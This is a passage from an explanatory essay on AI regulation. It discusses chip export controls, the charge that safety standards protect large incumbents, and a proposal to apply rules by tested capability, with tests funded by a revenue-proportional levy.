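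Controls on chips can slow developers that safety laws don't reach. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten these controls, according to Mowshowitz. The controls reduce a foreign developer's chance of reaching dangerous capability, but they don't make the developer more careful, and they may make its government less willing to agree to inspections.

### Do standards protect the incumbents?

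Critics suspect that large AI companies want rules because rules would hurt their smaller rivals. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti accuses the safety movement of trying to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the tools to defend against its misuse.

The economic part of this charge is plausible. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.04% from one with $50 billion. Large companies can also influence the rules, as Zuckerberg did with the accord, and may ask for precautions that they already take and newcomers can't afford. Fewer competitors could lower the total risk if each developer adds its own danger, but this would also concentrate power in the remaining companies and might remove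 a more careful newcomer.

But people may need a standard whatever its effect on competition. A small company that can build a dangerous system is as dangerous as a large one with the same system and habits, so exempting small companies could exempt a careless newcomer. Lawmakers could instead apply the rules to any model that reaches a certain level of capability in government tests, and fund the tests with an industry levy proportional to revenue. Start-ups with weak models would then have little to do to comply. A start-up with a dangerous model would have to meet the same standard as Google but would pay less for the tests.
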